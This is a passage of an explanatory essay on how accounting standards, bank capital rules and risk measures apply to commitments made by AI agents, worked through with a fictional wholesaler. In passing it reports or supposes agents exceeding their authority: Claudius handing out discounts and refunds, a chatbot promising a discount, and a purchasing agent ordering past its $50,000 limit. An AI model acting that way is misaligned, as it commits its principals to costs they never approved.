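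The replacement took effect in 2010. FASB's *Briefing Document* (2009) explains that a company must now consolidate a vehicle if it controls the activities that matter most and also bears losses or receives benefits. The final text, FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009), specifies losses or benefits that "could potentially be significant" to the vehicle, so a low expected loss is no longer enough to keep a vehicle off the balance sheet. Companies must also keep their assessment up to date, and qualifying vehicles are no longer exempt. SEC staff had expected the change to bring a significant portion of existing vehicles, including conduits, onto balance sheets. Deloitte's *Back on-balance sheet* (2010) reviewed the first months under the new rules.

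A disclosure rule for agents would repeat the mistake of 2003 if it let a company leave out commitments whose expected cost someone else bears. Suppose the wholesaler expects eight of its 400 price-match promises to cost it $100 each. If an insurer covered the first $800 of claims, it would bear most of the expected cost, but the wholesaler could still owe up to $39,200. Under a control test, the wholesaler would have to report all 400 promises because it decides what its agents may offer.

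A control test is harder to apply when a vendor runs the agent, but the wholesaler would struggle to argue that it doesn't control an agent that buys stock for it, on its instructions and with its money. The duty to reassess also matters because an agent can take on new commitments in an afternoon.

### Disclosure that could help the other side

In 2007, FASB started a project on loss contingencies, the US accounting term for possible losses from things like lawsuits and environmental claims. Deloitte's *Disclosure of Certain Loss Contingencies* (2012) reports that users of financial statements had asked for better information, particularly about litigation. FASB's first draft, in June 2008, drew 242 comment letters. Accounting Today's *FASB Cancels Loss Contingencies Disclosure Project* reports that many of the letter writers feared companies would have to waive attorney-client privilege,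 which keeps discussions with their lawyers confidential.

FASB tried again with a second draft in July 2010. According to Moss and Sachtleben's *Raising the Volume on the Remote*, it would have required companies to disclose some contingencies even if the chance of loss was remote, and to help readers judge how large each loss might be and when it might fall due. Listed companies would also have had to publish a table showing how the amounts they had recorded for contingencies changed over the period.

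Reed Smith (2012) quotes FASB's staff as reporting "overwhelming opposition" to both the first and second drafts, with concerns that the disclosures could prejudice a company's position in a lawsuit. The board could have kept exploring moderate changes, according to Gibson Dunn's *FASB Votes Against Continuing Loss Contingency Disclosure Reform Project* (2012), but in July 2012 it voted 5–2 to drop the project, as Cahill's *FASB Votes to Remove the Loss Contingencies Disclosure Project from its Agenda* (2012) records. One reason the board gave was that companies' disclosures had already improved.

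The concern about lawsuits is serious. A plaintiff who learns that a company has recorded $5 million for a case has little reason to settle for $2 million. A company with one large lawsuit would reveal its lawyers' opinion every time the figure in the table changed. Its shareholders, whom the disclosure was supposed to help, would pay for the larger settlement. Nobody knows how often this would have happened, because no company had to follow either draft.

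This objection applies to only some agent commitments. The wholesaler's customers already know what it promised them, so they would gain nothing from learning that it had made 400 such promises worth up to $40,000. But a supplier that learned the price limit in a standing order could charge the full limit. A customer in a dispute over whether an agent's promise is binding would benefit from knowing that the wholesaler expected to lose. The wholesaler could avoid most of these problems by publishing totals for large groups of commitments and keeping individual limits and disputed claims confidential. If it had only one supplier or one large dispute, though, the total would reveal as much as the details.

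### Swap reports and Archegos

After the 2008 crisis, governments required banks and investors to report derivatives to trade repositories, central databases that regulators can examine. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 divided this work between the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Clarus' *Archegos, Trade Repositories and Initial Margin* explains that the CFTC had repositories running in 2012. These covered swaps on share indices but not swaps on single companies' shares, which Archegos used and the Act had assigned to the SEC.

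The SEC registered its first repository for these swaps in May 2021 and set 8 November as the first compliance date, according to SEC (2021). Archegos had already failed in March. Its swaps were missing from the US reports because the SEC had taken more than a decade to put this part of the law into effect.

European regulators did have some of the data. EU banks had to report their swaps with Archegos, and *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), from the European Securities and Markets Authority, uses these reports to reconstruct what happened. The reports covered hundreds of trades with eight counterparties in six banking groups. The face value of Archegos's swaps nearly tripled during 2020. At the banks still reporting, it then more than quadrupled between mid-January and mid-March 2021. Archegos's position in one stock was 35 times larger in mid-March than the previous August. At the end of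 February, five stocks made up 80% of its bets on rising prices.

ESMA concluded that there had been warning signs two months before Archegos defaulted. But it published this analysis 14 months after the default, when it already knew which firm to look for. The data were also incomplete, because Archegos had done most of its reported trading through UK banks, which stopped reporting to the EU at the end of 2020. Its total in the EU reports therefore appeared to fall just as the firm was about to expand. A week before the default, its fast-growing position in one stock was just over 3% of the freely traded shares, according to the EU reports. Archegos was also a family office, a firm that invests one family's money, so it didn't have to file the reports on its overall finances that a hedge fund must.

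More reporting might not have been enough in the United States either. The trade magazine article *Archegos shows up US swaps reporting shambles* argues that existing swap data had so many problems that the SEC's pending rules would not have fixed them. In December 2021, the SEC proposed that investors with very large positions in these swaps disclose them publicly, but it never adopted the rule. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* lists it among the proposals the agency withdrew in June 2025.

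A register of agents' commitments could fail in the same way if its entries were accurate but nobody added them up. If the wholesaler's agents ran on several vendors' software, someone would need to identify the wholesaler as the principal in every vendor's records, group the orders by trigger, and compare the total with the board's tolerance. They would also have to update the total often, such as every day, because an analysis a year later would come too late for the wholesaler to stop its agents and prevent the losses.

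### Does it matter where the figure appears?

In principle, investors can use a figure in the notes as well as one on the balance sheet. Ahmed, Kilic and Lobo tested this in a 2006 study of US banks' derivatives. Before an accounting change around 2000, banks recorded some derivatives at fair value on the balance sheet and gave the fair value of others only in the notes. The researchers estimated how strongly a bank's share price was related to the fair values reported in each place.

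Among banks that held both types, share prices were related to the derivatives recorded on the balance sheet but not significantly related to those disclosed only in the notes. Ahmed, Kilic and Lobo then looked at banks that had reported derivatives only in the notes until the change forced them to put the amounts on the balance sheet. The relationship with share prices was insignificant before the change and significant afterwards. The second comparison is more persuasive because it follows the same banks through the change instead of comparing two types of derivative.

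The result could mean that investors ignored the notes, or that they rightly gave them less weight because banks and auditors take more care over figures that go on the balance sheet. Either would be a problem for agents' commitments, most of which can't go on the balance sheet. The figures need to be prominent if investors overlook notes, and somebody independent needs to check the register if investors distrust notes.

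In 2012, Callahan, Smith and Spencer studied how FIN 46 affected companies' cost of equity capital, which is the return that shareholders demand. They compared companies that had to change their accounts because of the rule with companies it didn't affect, and found that the affected companies' cost of capital rose. Consolidation changes how a company reports a vehicle, not what the vehicle owes, so the increase suggests that investors had underestimated the debt while it was off the balance sheet.

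That is a sign to investors that the rule worked, but it gives finance directors a reason to avoid the rule, as the banks in Bens and Monahan's study did. A company that voluntarily published its agents' maximum exposure could face a similar penalty, since lenders would see its $4.54 million but no figure from competitors with just as many agents. A mandatory rule would remove that disadvantage if it covered every company that uses agents in the same way.

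## Which agent commitments belong on the balance sheet, and which in the notes?

Accounting standards cover what a company owes, whoever or whatever made the promise, so they already apply to commitments made by AI agents. The fictional wholesaler's agents have made commitments that could cost it up to $4.54 million, but it would record only about $800 of that as a liability and would probably disclose none of the rest in the notes. Under both international and US rules, a company records as a liability only what it already owes at the end of the reporting period, and most of what agents commit to isn't owed to anyone yet.

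### The international tests

IAS 37, published by the IFRS Foundation, allows a company to record a provision only if it has a present legal or constructive obligation from a past event, payment is probable, and the amount can be estimated reliably.

A legal obligation comes from a contract, a statute or some other operation of law. A constructive obligation exists if the company has indicated through past practice, a published policy or a specific enough statement that it accepts a responsibility, and others now have good reason to expect it to follow through. Either way, the past event must leave the company with no realistic alternative to paying.

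Under IAS 37, "probable" means more likely than not. A provision also requires a reliable estimate, but the standard assumes that a company can estimate a range of outcomes in all but extremely rare cases. A company therefore couldn't easily leave out a provision just because its agents are hard to predict.

Unless the chance of paying is remote, the company must disclose a contingent liability in the notes and, if practicable, estimate its financial effect.

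### The US tests

The US rule for uncertain losses dates from 1975. *AU Section 337B* (1975), part of the standards of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, reproduces the original wording. A company records a loss if it has probably incurred a liability by the date of the accounts and can reasonably estimate the amount. "Probable" means the confirming event is likely to occur, and "remote" means the chance is slight. Anything in between is "reasonably possible", and the company discloses it in the notes without recording it.

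The US rule gives no percentages. *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025), a handbook from the accounting firm KPMG, interprets "probable" as a high likelihood. KPMG believes that companies use "remote" in practice for a chance of 10% or less. A company with a 60% chance of having to pay would therefore record the loss under IAS 37 but probably only disclose it under US rules.

The term "contingent liability" can also refer to opposite treatments in two sets of accounts. Under IAS 37, a contingent liability never appears on the balance sheet, but KPMG uses the term for an uncertain loss that a company has already recorded there.

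Under US rules, KPMG explains, a company has no present obligation until the event that creates one occurs, even if that event is virtually certain. A standing order that will almost certainly trigger tomorrow therefore adds nothing to today's liabilities.

Guarantees are the main exception. Under a US rule first issued in 2002, a company that guarantees someone else's debt or performance generally records a liability as soon as it gives the guarantee, even if it never expects to pay. International rules treat guarantees of debt similarly. Suppose one of the wholesaler's agents tells a supplier that the wholesaler will pay for a shipment if a customer doesn't. If the promise is binding, the wholesaler must record a liability from that moment. The US rule excludes guarantees of a company's own future performance, so it doesn't apply when the agent promises that the wholesaler itself will match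 a price.

### Why purchase orders usually stay off the balance sheet

An undelivered purchase order is an executory contract. At market prices, it is worth about zero because the right to the goods offsets the duty to pay. If the wholesaler recorded that right and duty separately, its $1.8 million of undelivered orders would add $1.8 million to both its assets and its liabilities. It would look more indebted, although its net assets would be unchanged.

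The wholesaler must record a provision if an order becomes onerous. Suppose an agent orders 1,000 cases at $50 each, and the price then falls, so the wholesaler expects to resell them for only $42 each. It would lose $8,000 by taking delivery, but the supplier will cancel the order for a fee of $5,000. IAS 37 measures the provision at the lower of these two amounts, so the wholesaler records $5,000. If all 50 agents had placed such an order, it would have to record $250,000 at once, even though the orders had not appeared in its accounts before the price fell.

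US rules likewise require companies to record net losses on firm orders for inventory. Under IAS 37, an order creates no obligation if the buyer can cancel it without paying compensation. The IFRS Foundation gives routine purchase orders as an example.

Ordinary orders rarely appear in the notes either. US rules require a specific note about a purchase obligation only if it meets three conditions. The buyer must be largely unable to cancel it, it must have more than a year to run, and the parties must have negotiated it as part of arranging finance for the facilities that will supply the goods or for related costs. A 20-year contract that helped a supplier borrow money for a pipeline could qualify, but the wholesaler's orders for next month's stock don't because they have less than a year to run.

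### The wholesaler's commitments under both sets of rules

| Commitment | Most it can cost | International rules | US rules | Recorded now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 standing orders | $2.5 million | No obligation, so no liability and no note | Same | $0 |
| Undelivered purchase orders | $1.8 million | Provision only if onerous; otherwise no note | Net loss on firm orders; otherwise no specific note | $0 unless loss-making |
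| 400 price-match promises | $40,000 | Expected refunds | Same | About $800 |
| One payment token | $200,000 a month | Nothing until the agent uses it | Same | $0 |
| 30 access tokens | No stated limit | Nothing until use creates a debt or a claim | Same | $0 |

IAS 37 assesses price-match promises as a class and weights each possible outcome by its probability. If an agent has made such promises to 400 customers who have already bought something, and each promise has a 2% chance of leading to a $100 claim, the expected cost is $800.

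In practice, the wholesaler would probably reach the same result under IFRS 15, the revenue standard, which applies instead of IAS 37 to contracts with customers. Under IFRS 15, a refund of part of the price reduces revenue. US revenue rules are nearly identical. If a customer hasn't bought anything yet, the promise is only an offer to sell at a lower price, and the wholesaler records nothing unless it has bound itself to sell at a loss.

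An agent that tells a supplier about a standing order may bind the wholesaler it acts for, but the order usually doesn't enter the accounts. Neither side has performed the resulting purchase contract, so IAS 37 doesn't apply unless the contract is onerous.

For the tokens, the date of any misuse matters because, under the 1975 rule, the cause of a liability must come before the date of the accounts, although the company doesn't have to know about it by then. If a company affected by the Drift thefts of August 2025 had accounts that ended on 31 July, it would have had no liability at that date, but it might have needed to disclose the theft if it hadn't yet published those accounts. If its accounts ended on 31 August, it would have had to consider what it might owe its customers, even if it discovered the theft in September.

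### An agent that keeps giving refunds

Suppose a customer service agent refunds dissatisfied customers even though neither the law nor the contract requires it. A few refunds probably create no obligation. But after several months, customers may expect them.

The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets Illustrative Examples* describes a shop with a well-known policy of refunding unhappy customers. Under this policy, each sale creates a constructive obligation, so the shop has to estimate refunds on goods it has already sold, including refunds nobody has requested yet.

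The shop in the example chose its policy, but an agent could establish the same pattern without any manager deciding on it. IAS 37 does not specify how many refunds make an "established pattern of past practice", or whether a person must have approved them. But the test depends on what customers can reasonably expect, and they see only the company's conduct. So the company would struggle to argue that a year of refunds didn't count because software had given them.

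How many customers know about the refunds also matters. Anthropic's staff told each other about Claudius's discount codes, so many of them could expect a discount. A refund that an agent gives privately to one person raises fewer expectations.

The cost of a refund depends on whether the customer returns the goods. *Sale or Return Goods*, from the accountancy training site aCOWtancy, describes a retailer that sells 1,000 items at $50 each and expects customers to return 10% of them. The retailer would record a refund liability of $5,000 and, because each item cost $30, an asset of up to $3,000 for the goods it expects back. If an agent lets customers keep the refunded goods, the retailer has the liability without the asset.

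A company that wants to end this obligation should tell its customers as well as change the agent's instructions. Even then, it may owe refunds on earlier sales to people who bought expecting one.

### A promise beyond the agent's authority

In an earlier example, a purchasing agent with a $50,000 limit ordered $80,000 of stock. Suppose the wholesaler refuses the delivery and the supplier claims its lost profit. Lawyers estimate that the wholesaler would owe between $10,000 and $30,000 if it lost, with every amount in that range equally likely. The accounting then depends on its chance of losing:

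| Chance that the wholesaler must pay | International rules | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Record $20,000 | Record $10,000 and disclose the possible further loss |
| 60% | Record $20,000 | Probably disclose only |
| 30% | Disclose | Disclose |
| 5% | Neither | Neither |

The amounts in the first row differ because IAS 37 uses the midpoint of such a range and US rules use the lowest figure. Even if the agent's vendor has agreed to cover the loss, IAS 37 requires the wholesaler to record the whole liability. The wholesaler can record the reimbursement as a separate asset only when it is virtually certain to receive it.

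IAS 37 treats doubt about whether an obligation exists as rare, and gives a disputed lawsuit as an example. Courts haven't settled when a company is bound by an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, so companies that use many agents may face this doubt routinely. Getting a legal opinion on each promise would cost more than most of the promises are worth. A company could more sensibly assess similar promises together, using its record of how often it has had to honor such promises.

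US rules also let companies omit a possible claim if the other side has shown no awareness of it, unless somebody will probably make the claim and there is a reasonable possibility that it will succeed. A company could therefore leave out an agent's unauthorized promise to a customer who hasn't followed up. This is sensible for one forgotten chat, but less so for thousands of chats containing the same promise, because one successful claim could prompt many others.

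### Thousands of small amounts

Companies don't have to report immaterial items, but existing rules don't allow them to dismiss an agent's refunds one at a time. A single $40 refund is immaterial to almost any company, while 30,000 of them come to $1.2 million. Under international standards, information is material if it could reasonably influence readers, either individually or in combination with other information. SEC staff guidance from 1999 similarly tells companies to consider errors together as well as separately.

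IAS 37 lets a company group items that are similar enough to share a single description. Ordinary product warranties can form one class, but a company shouldn't add warranties that are the subject of lawsuits. A company could still go wrong by dividing its agents' promises into refunds, store credits, discounts and free deliveries, and then judging each group too small to matter. Claudius's refunds tripled as its discounts fell, so anyone assessing materiality would need to look across the groups. The class test doesn't apply to the wholesaler's 50 standing orders, because none of them is an obligation.

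### The proposed changes to IAS 37

In November 2024, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) proposed changes to IAS 37 that would split the first test, the present obligation, into three conditions. The company must have an obligation, the obligation must be to transfer an economic resource, and it must exist because of a past event. The IFRS Foundation expects companies to recognize some provisions earlier as a result (*Project update*, 2026).

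Under the draft, a company has an obligation if it has "no practical ability to avoid" a responsibility. For legal duties, the IASB first proposed that this test would be met only if breaking the duty was expected to cost the company significantly more than keeping it. According to IASB's *Recognition—Legal obligations* (2025), respondents objected that this would exclude some duties enforceable in court. Under that proposal, a company would seem to have no obligation if the compensation for breaking a promise was about the same as the cost of keeping it.

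This matters for small promises, such as the discount Air Canada's chatbot offered. Refusing the discount cost the airline little more than giving it would have, so under the original draft it could have argued that it had no obligation. In December 2025, the IASB tentatively decided that the other party's right to ask a judicial body to enforce the duty or award compensation is enough, as IASB's *Cover paper* (2026) records. A passenger's right to go to a small-claims tribunal should meet that test, even if few passengers would use it.

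The transfer condition matters more for purchasing agents. A company has an obligation to transfer a resource if it must give something up without gaining a right to something else from the same party. If it gains such a right, as when it pays for goods, it has an obligation to exchange resources. An obligation to exchange would meet the condition only if its terms were unfavorable to the company.

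Some European standard-setters thought the transfer condition unnecessary, since an obligation that can't lead to a transfer would fail the "probable" test anyway. IASB staff agreed in *Recognition—Transfer condition* (2026) that the condition makes no difference to what companies record, but wanted to keep it because it determines what they disclose. An obligation to transfer that will probably cost nothing is still a contingent liability, so a company may have to describe it in the notes. An obligation to exchange on fair terms is neither a liability nor a contingent liability, so none of IAS 37's disclosure rules apply to it. All 13 IASB members voted in February 2026 to keep the condition.

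An agent's binding promise to refund a customer who keeps the goods would be an obligation to transfer. To be an exchange, it would have to give the wholesaler a right to receive something from the customer. IASB staff specify that a benefit such as a better reputation is not enough, so any loyalty the refund earns wouldn't count. The purchase orders are obligations to exchange, however many the agents place, so the change would confirm that their $1.8 million total doesn't belong in IAS 37's notes.

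The IASB hasn't finished revising IAS 37. On 18 November 2026, it discussed government levies and how companies would move to the new rules (IASB, 2026). It also discussed the guidance that accompanies IAS 37 but made no decisions on it. IASB's *Plan for completing redeliberations* (2026) lists further steps before the changes become final, including assessing their costs and benefits and deciding whether to consult again.

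### Charging a budget when the agent places the order

Recording a liability doesn't provide the money to pay it, and the US rules that KPMG reproduces include a warning against confusing the accounting entry with funding. Recording a liability also doesn't stop an agent from placing another order. Many US state and local governments use a method called encumbrance accounting, which does limit further spending.

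Suppose a city department has $250,000 left in its budget and orders $50,000 of supplies. Its finance system immediately sets aside that amount, called an encumbrance, which leaves $200,000 available. Five such orders use up the budget, and the system rejects a sixth. If the first delivery is invoiced at $49,000, the city removes the $50,000 encumbrance, records $49,000 of spending and returns $1,000 to the available budget. US federal agencies follow a similar procedure, and federal law forbids officials to commit more than Congress has provided.

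An encumbrance is not a liability, because the supplier hasn't delivered anything yet, so the city's balance sheet would treat the order much as the wholesaler's does. Encumbrances are a separate budget record, so a company could keep one for its agents without waiting for the IASB or FASB to change anything.

The method has two weaknesses for agents. It reserves money only when somebody places an order, so the wholesaler's standing orders would use none of the budget until the price alert arrived. The system would then approve five purchases and reject the other 45, if it processed them one at a time. Some governments also reserve money earlier, when an employee requests a purchase. If the wholesaler did this for standing orders, it would need to reserve $2.5 million, most of which it might never spend.

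The other weakness is that encumbrances suit purchases with a known price. A promise to match any competitor's price has no purchase order, and the finance system would have no record of it unless the agent reported it.

### Charging the expected cost when the agent makes the promise

Another public-sector method, introduced by the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, deals better with such promises. Before the Act, the US budget recorded loans and guarantees mainly when cash moved. A $100 million loan looked as expensive as a $100 million grant, although most borrowers would repay, while a guarantee of the same loan looked free until the borrower defaulted. Agencies therefore had a reason to help borrowers with guarantees instead of loans, whatever the guarantees eventually cost.

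The Act requires agencies to estimate the lifetime cost of each group of loans or guarantees, in today's money and excluding administrative expenses. If the government expects to lose $5 million on $100 million of guarantees after fees and recoveries, the program's budget cost is $5 million. Agencies generally need budget authority for that amount before committing to the guarantees, and they revise the estimates in later years.

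A company could charge its departments for the commitments their agents make. If customer service had to pay $800 from its own budget when its agents made 400 price-match promises, its manager would have a reason to check whether the promises were worthwhile. Departments would also stop seeing discount codes and store credits as free if they were charged for them.

But the estimates can be badly wrong. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that the Education Department had originally expected 25 years of student loans to earn the government $114 billion. By 2021, the department expected them to cost $197 billion, partly because of emergency relief during the pandemic. A company that recently started using agents has far less history to estimate from.

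Even an accurate expected cost may give little warning of a large loss. FASB's test for conduits had the same weakness. If the wholesaler's purchasing department had a 2% chance each month of losing $625,000 on its standing orders, its monthly charge would be only $12,500.

### Should agents have accounting rules of their own?

Some of the reasoning behind the existing rules fits agents poorly. The wholesaler records no liability for its standing orders because it can still withdraw them. Being able to withdraw is much less useful if 50 agents respond to an alert within a minute, before any manager has seen the alert. The US guarantee rule also shows that standard-setters can require companies to record a promise immediately, even if they will probably never have to pay.

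But a standing order, unlike a guarantee, isn't a promise to anyone. If the wholesaler recorded a $2.5 million liability for its standing orders, it would be reporting a debt with no creditor and a hypothetical right to stock. Readers would find it harder to tell what the company owes. The wholesaler couldn't record expected losses on the orders either, because IAS 37 bars provisions for future operating losses.

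A rule just for agents would also need to define "agent". For decades, shops have used software to reorder stock automatically, and it isn't obvious why a purchase should be a liability if a language model triggers it but not if a simple program does. A company could avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every order.

Standard-setters have faced a similar question about climate pledges. In 2024, the committee that interprets international standards considered a manufacturer that had promised to cut its emissions and offset the rest from a certain year onward. The committee concluded that publishing the promise didn't create a present obligation. The manufacturer would owe the offsets only once it had emitted the gases they were meant to cover. The committee decided that existing principles were adequate, even though the pledges were new and often large.

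The same approach works reasonably well for agents' refunds and disputed promises, so there is little reason to change the tests for what companies record. The IASB's slow pace is another reason to rely on general principles. Two years after proposing fairly modest changes to IAS 37, it is still discussing them, and a definition of an AI agent written in 2024 might already need replacing.

The case for changing the notes is stronger, but it isn't specific to agents. Even if employees had placed all $1.8 million of the wholesaler's undelivered orders, its accounts would not have disclosed them. A requirement for every buyer to report firm purchase commitments by amount and due date would fix this. Until 2020, the SEC required most listed companies to do so in a table of contractual obligations. That table would still have left out the $2.5 million of standing orders, because no seller had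 yet agreed to fill them.

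## How can the exposure be measured before it is triggered?

The fictional wholesaler's accounts contain no figure for its 50 standing orders, so its managers would have to calculate one. The orders could cost up to $2.5 million, but on average they cost far less. Traders and insurers also hold positions and policies that usually cost little but occasionally a great deal, and they use several measures together.

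### Four measures

Suppose a company holds n commitments. Commitment i has a probability pᵢ of being triggered during the period and would then cost mᵢ. X is the total the company pays.

- Maximum outlay is what the company pays if everything triggers: m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ.
- Expected outlay is the average over all possible outcomes: p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ.
- Value-at-risk is the amount that X will not exceed with a given probability. At 95%, it is the smallest v for which P(X ≤ v) ≥ 0.95.
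- Expected shortfall is the average of X over the worst cases. At 95%, it is the sum of probability × outlay over the worst 5% of outcomes, divided by 0.05.

The maximum outlay can be calculated without any probabilities, but the expected outlay requires the probability of each trigger. Value-at-risk and expected shortfall also depend on how closely the triggers are linked, which is much harder to estimate.

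### Fifty standing orders

Each of the wholesaler's 50 orders is for $50,000. An order with a 2% chance of triggering each month, as assumed earlier, has about a 4% chance of triggering over two months. The expected outlay for those two months is about 50 × 4% × $50,000, or $100,000, whether or not the orders share a trigger.

If the orders are independent, the chance that exactly k of them trigger is the number of ways to choose k orders out of 50, multiplied by 0.04ᵏ × 0.96⁵⁰⁻ᵏ. The chance that at most four trigger is 95.1%, so the 95% value-at-risk is four orders, or $200,000. The chance is 98.6% for at most five and 99.6% for at most six, so the 99% value-at-risk is six orders, or $300,000.

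If one price alert triggers all 50 orders, the wholesaler has a 96% chance of paying nothing and a 4% chance of paying $2.5 million. The 95% value-at-risk is $0, because the chance of paying nothing is above 95%. The worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 4% in which every order triggers and another 1% in which none does. The 95% expected shortfall is therefore (4% × $2.5 million + 1% × $0) ÷ 5%, or $2.0 million.

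| Measure | Independent triggers | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum outlay | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected outlay | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 95% value-at-risk | $200,000 | $0 |
| 99% value-at-risk | $300,000 | $2.5 million |
| 95% expected shortfall | $268,000 | $2.0 million |

Neither the expected outlay nor the maximum shows the difference between these two situations. A manager who saw only the 95% value-at-risk would conclude that the shared trigger was safer, although it is the one that could cost the wholesaler $2.5 million in a single morning.

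Value-at-risk can also jump after a small change in an estimate. If the chance of the price alert were 5.1% instead of 4%, the 95% value-at-risk would go from $0 to $2.5 million, while the expected shortfall would rise only from $2.0 million to $2.5 million. A manager who wanted a low number could also choose a shorter period. Over one month, with a 2% chance of the alert, even the 97% value-at-risk is $0.

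Adding up separate value-at-risk figures can also understate the total exposure. A single order has a 96% chance of costing nothing, so its 95% value-at-risk is $0. If 50 departments each ran one agent and reported this figure, the total would be $0, but 50 independent orders together have a value-at-risk of $200,000. Adding up the expected shortfall of each order, $40,000, gives $2.0 million, which is exactly right if the orders share a trigger and too high if they are independent. A company that doesn't know how closely its agents' triggers are linked is better off adding expected shortfalls, even though the total may be too high.

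Expected shortfall still depends on the estimated chance of the trigger. If the alert had a 1% chance instead of 4%, the 95% figure would be $500,000. The wholesaler probably can't tell from its own records which estimate is right. An event with a 2% chance each month has a 62% chance of not happening in two years, and few companies have used purchasing agents for longer than that. This is a good reason to report the maximum outlay too, and to note which commitments share a trigger.

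### Cash paid out and money lost

The figures so far measure the wholesaler's cash outlay. Its loss is outlay × (1 − recovery rate), because resale recovers part of the outlay. If all 50 orders trigger, the wholesaler loses $625,000 at the 75% recovery rate used earlier, but $1.875 million if resale recovers only 25%. The expected loss also triples, from $25,000 to $75,000.

Cancelling could be cheaper than reselling. If every supplier agreed to the $5,000 fee in the earlier example of an onerous order, the wholesaler could cancel all 50 orders for $250,000, provided it acted before delivery.

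A recovery rate from past sales could be right for a single order, but it is likely to be too optimistic when many orders share a trigger. The wholesaler may usually get 75% back when it has one surplus order to sell. If the price alert triggered all 50 orders, the wholesaler would have 50 times as much to sell, possibly in the same falling market that set off the alert, and could recover far less than 75%.

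The wholesaler needs to know both amounts because it pays first and recovers later. Even if it later recovers 75%, it has to find $2.5 million when the invoices arrive. AIG had a similar problem in 2008, when it needed cash for collateral regardless of what its swaps would eventually cost. The board should also say whether its $250,000 tolerance applies to cash or losses. Six triggered orders would exceed a limit on cash, but at 75% recovery it would take 21 to exceed a limit on losses.

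### Counting part of a promise as if it were a loan

Banks have to measure a similar exposure when a customer has an unused credit line. Under the standard method in bank capital rules, a bank multiplies the unused amount by a fixed percentage, called a credit conversion factor, and treats the result as money already lent, without estimating the chance that the customer will borrow. With a factor of 40%, an unused line of $1 million counts as a $400,000 loan when the bank works out how much capital it needs.

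The percentages come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards countries write into their own law. The first set dates from the 1988 accord, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee. The committee's *Standardised approach* (2019) contains a later set, and the current values follow from *Basel III* (2017), the committee's reforms after the financial crisis.

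| Type of commitment | 1988 accord | 2019 rulebook | Current rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one year | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Over one year | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Bank can cancel at any time without notice | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Under the 1988 values, a bank could promise credit for 364 days, renew the promise every year and never count it. The current values remove the advantage of short terms and give some weight to promises that a bank can withdraw at will.

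The Basel Committee's current rulebook sets separate factors for other items. Guarantees of debt and agreements that are certain to lead to an asset purchase count at 100%. Performance bonds and warranties count at 50%, and short-term letters of credit for shipments of goods count at 20%.

The European Union has adopted the same five percentages, according to PwC's *The EBA’s plan to tackle off-balance sheet items*. The law firm Cadwalader reports that US regulators have proposed 40% for commitments that a bank can't cancel unconditionally. Comments on the US plan are due by 18 June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026).

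A standing order isn't a commitment in the Basel sense, because no customer has accepted it. The nearest equivalent is a credit line that the bank can cancel at any time. At the 10% rate for such credit lines, the wholesaler's $2.5 million of orders would count as $250,000, compared with $1 million at the ordinary 40% rate.

The choice between the two factors depends on whether the wholesaler could cancel in time. The Basel Committee tells supervisors to consider a higher factor if something limits banks' ability to cancel in practice. EBA (2025), the EU banking authority's final report on this subject, includes draft standards on what those limits might be. The wholesaler's agents could all buy before anyone had time to cancel, so 40% is the more realistic choice.

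Neither result resembles the outcome under a shared trigger, when the wholesaler pays either nothing or $2.5 million. A conversion factor works best for a bank with thousands of borrowers, because some use their credit lines while others don't. It worked badly for the conduits of 2007, whose investors stopped buying at nearly the same time. The percentages also come from bank lending, so there is no particular reason to expect them to suit purchasing agents. If the wholesaler treated its price-match promises like warranties, they would count as $20,000, which is 25 times their expected cost.

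Fixed percentages make companies' figures comparable, and a manager can't reduce them with an optimistic forecast. The manager could still be tempted to describe every order as cancellable.

### Payment and access tokens

The maximum outlay on a payment token depends on its spending limit and on how long someone could use it. The wholesaler's token allows $200,000 a month, so a token that lasted a year could cost $2.4 million if nobody noticed the misuse. If the company would notice, the maximum depends more on how long it takes to revoke the token than on the expiry date. In the Drift theft, the tokens were revoked 12 days after the attackers first used them. In 12 days, a thief with the wholesaler's token could spend $200,000, or $400,000 if the monthly limit reset during that time.

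The wholesaler can't calculate a maximum outlay for its 30 access tokens because they have no spending limit. What a thief could do with each token depends on which systems it opens, whether it permits changes or only reading, and how many customers' records it exposes. The company can record these facts even if it can't assign them a monetary value.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard form for such a record, listing an agent's tools, permissions, credential scope, approval requirements and logs. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents and found that seven combined high autonomy with high-risk tools. They then made 33 changes to the records, such as widening a permission or removing an approval step, and their software detected all of them. This helps a company notice when a token gives an agent more access than before. The form also produces a risk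 score out of 100, but the score only ranks agents for review. The highest score among the 13 was 71, which can't be converted into a probability or a sum of money.

The chance of misuse is the number companies know least about. Suppose a thief who stole the payment token would spend one month's limit. If the chance of this were 0.1% a year, the expected outlay would be $200, and if it were 5%, it would be $10,000. Both percentages are invented, and a company with few tokens and no past thefts has no data for choosing between them. It can at least check who holds the tokens. The Drift theft spread so widely because one vendor held tokens for all the affected companies. If one vendor holds all 30 of the wholesaler's access tokens, a single theft from that vendor could likewise expose all of them.

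### Estimating risk from records of past runs

Several papers from 2026 propose pricing an agent's risk from what it does during a task. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes a method for insurers based on run records, the logs of every action an agent took. Ordinary software, without a language model, sorts the actions into types such as reading, paying and deleting. Each action then gets a score, r = α × W. The factor α measures how hard the action is to reverse, from 0 for reading a file to 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion. W combines how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it acted, and how clearly the log would show that the action caused a loss.

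The score for a whole run, R, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average for the worst fifth of actions. The formula p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6R)) converts R into a chance of failure. Multiplying p by the money at stake gives the expected loss.

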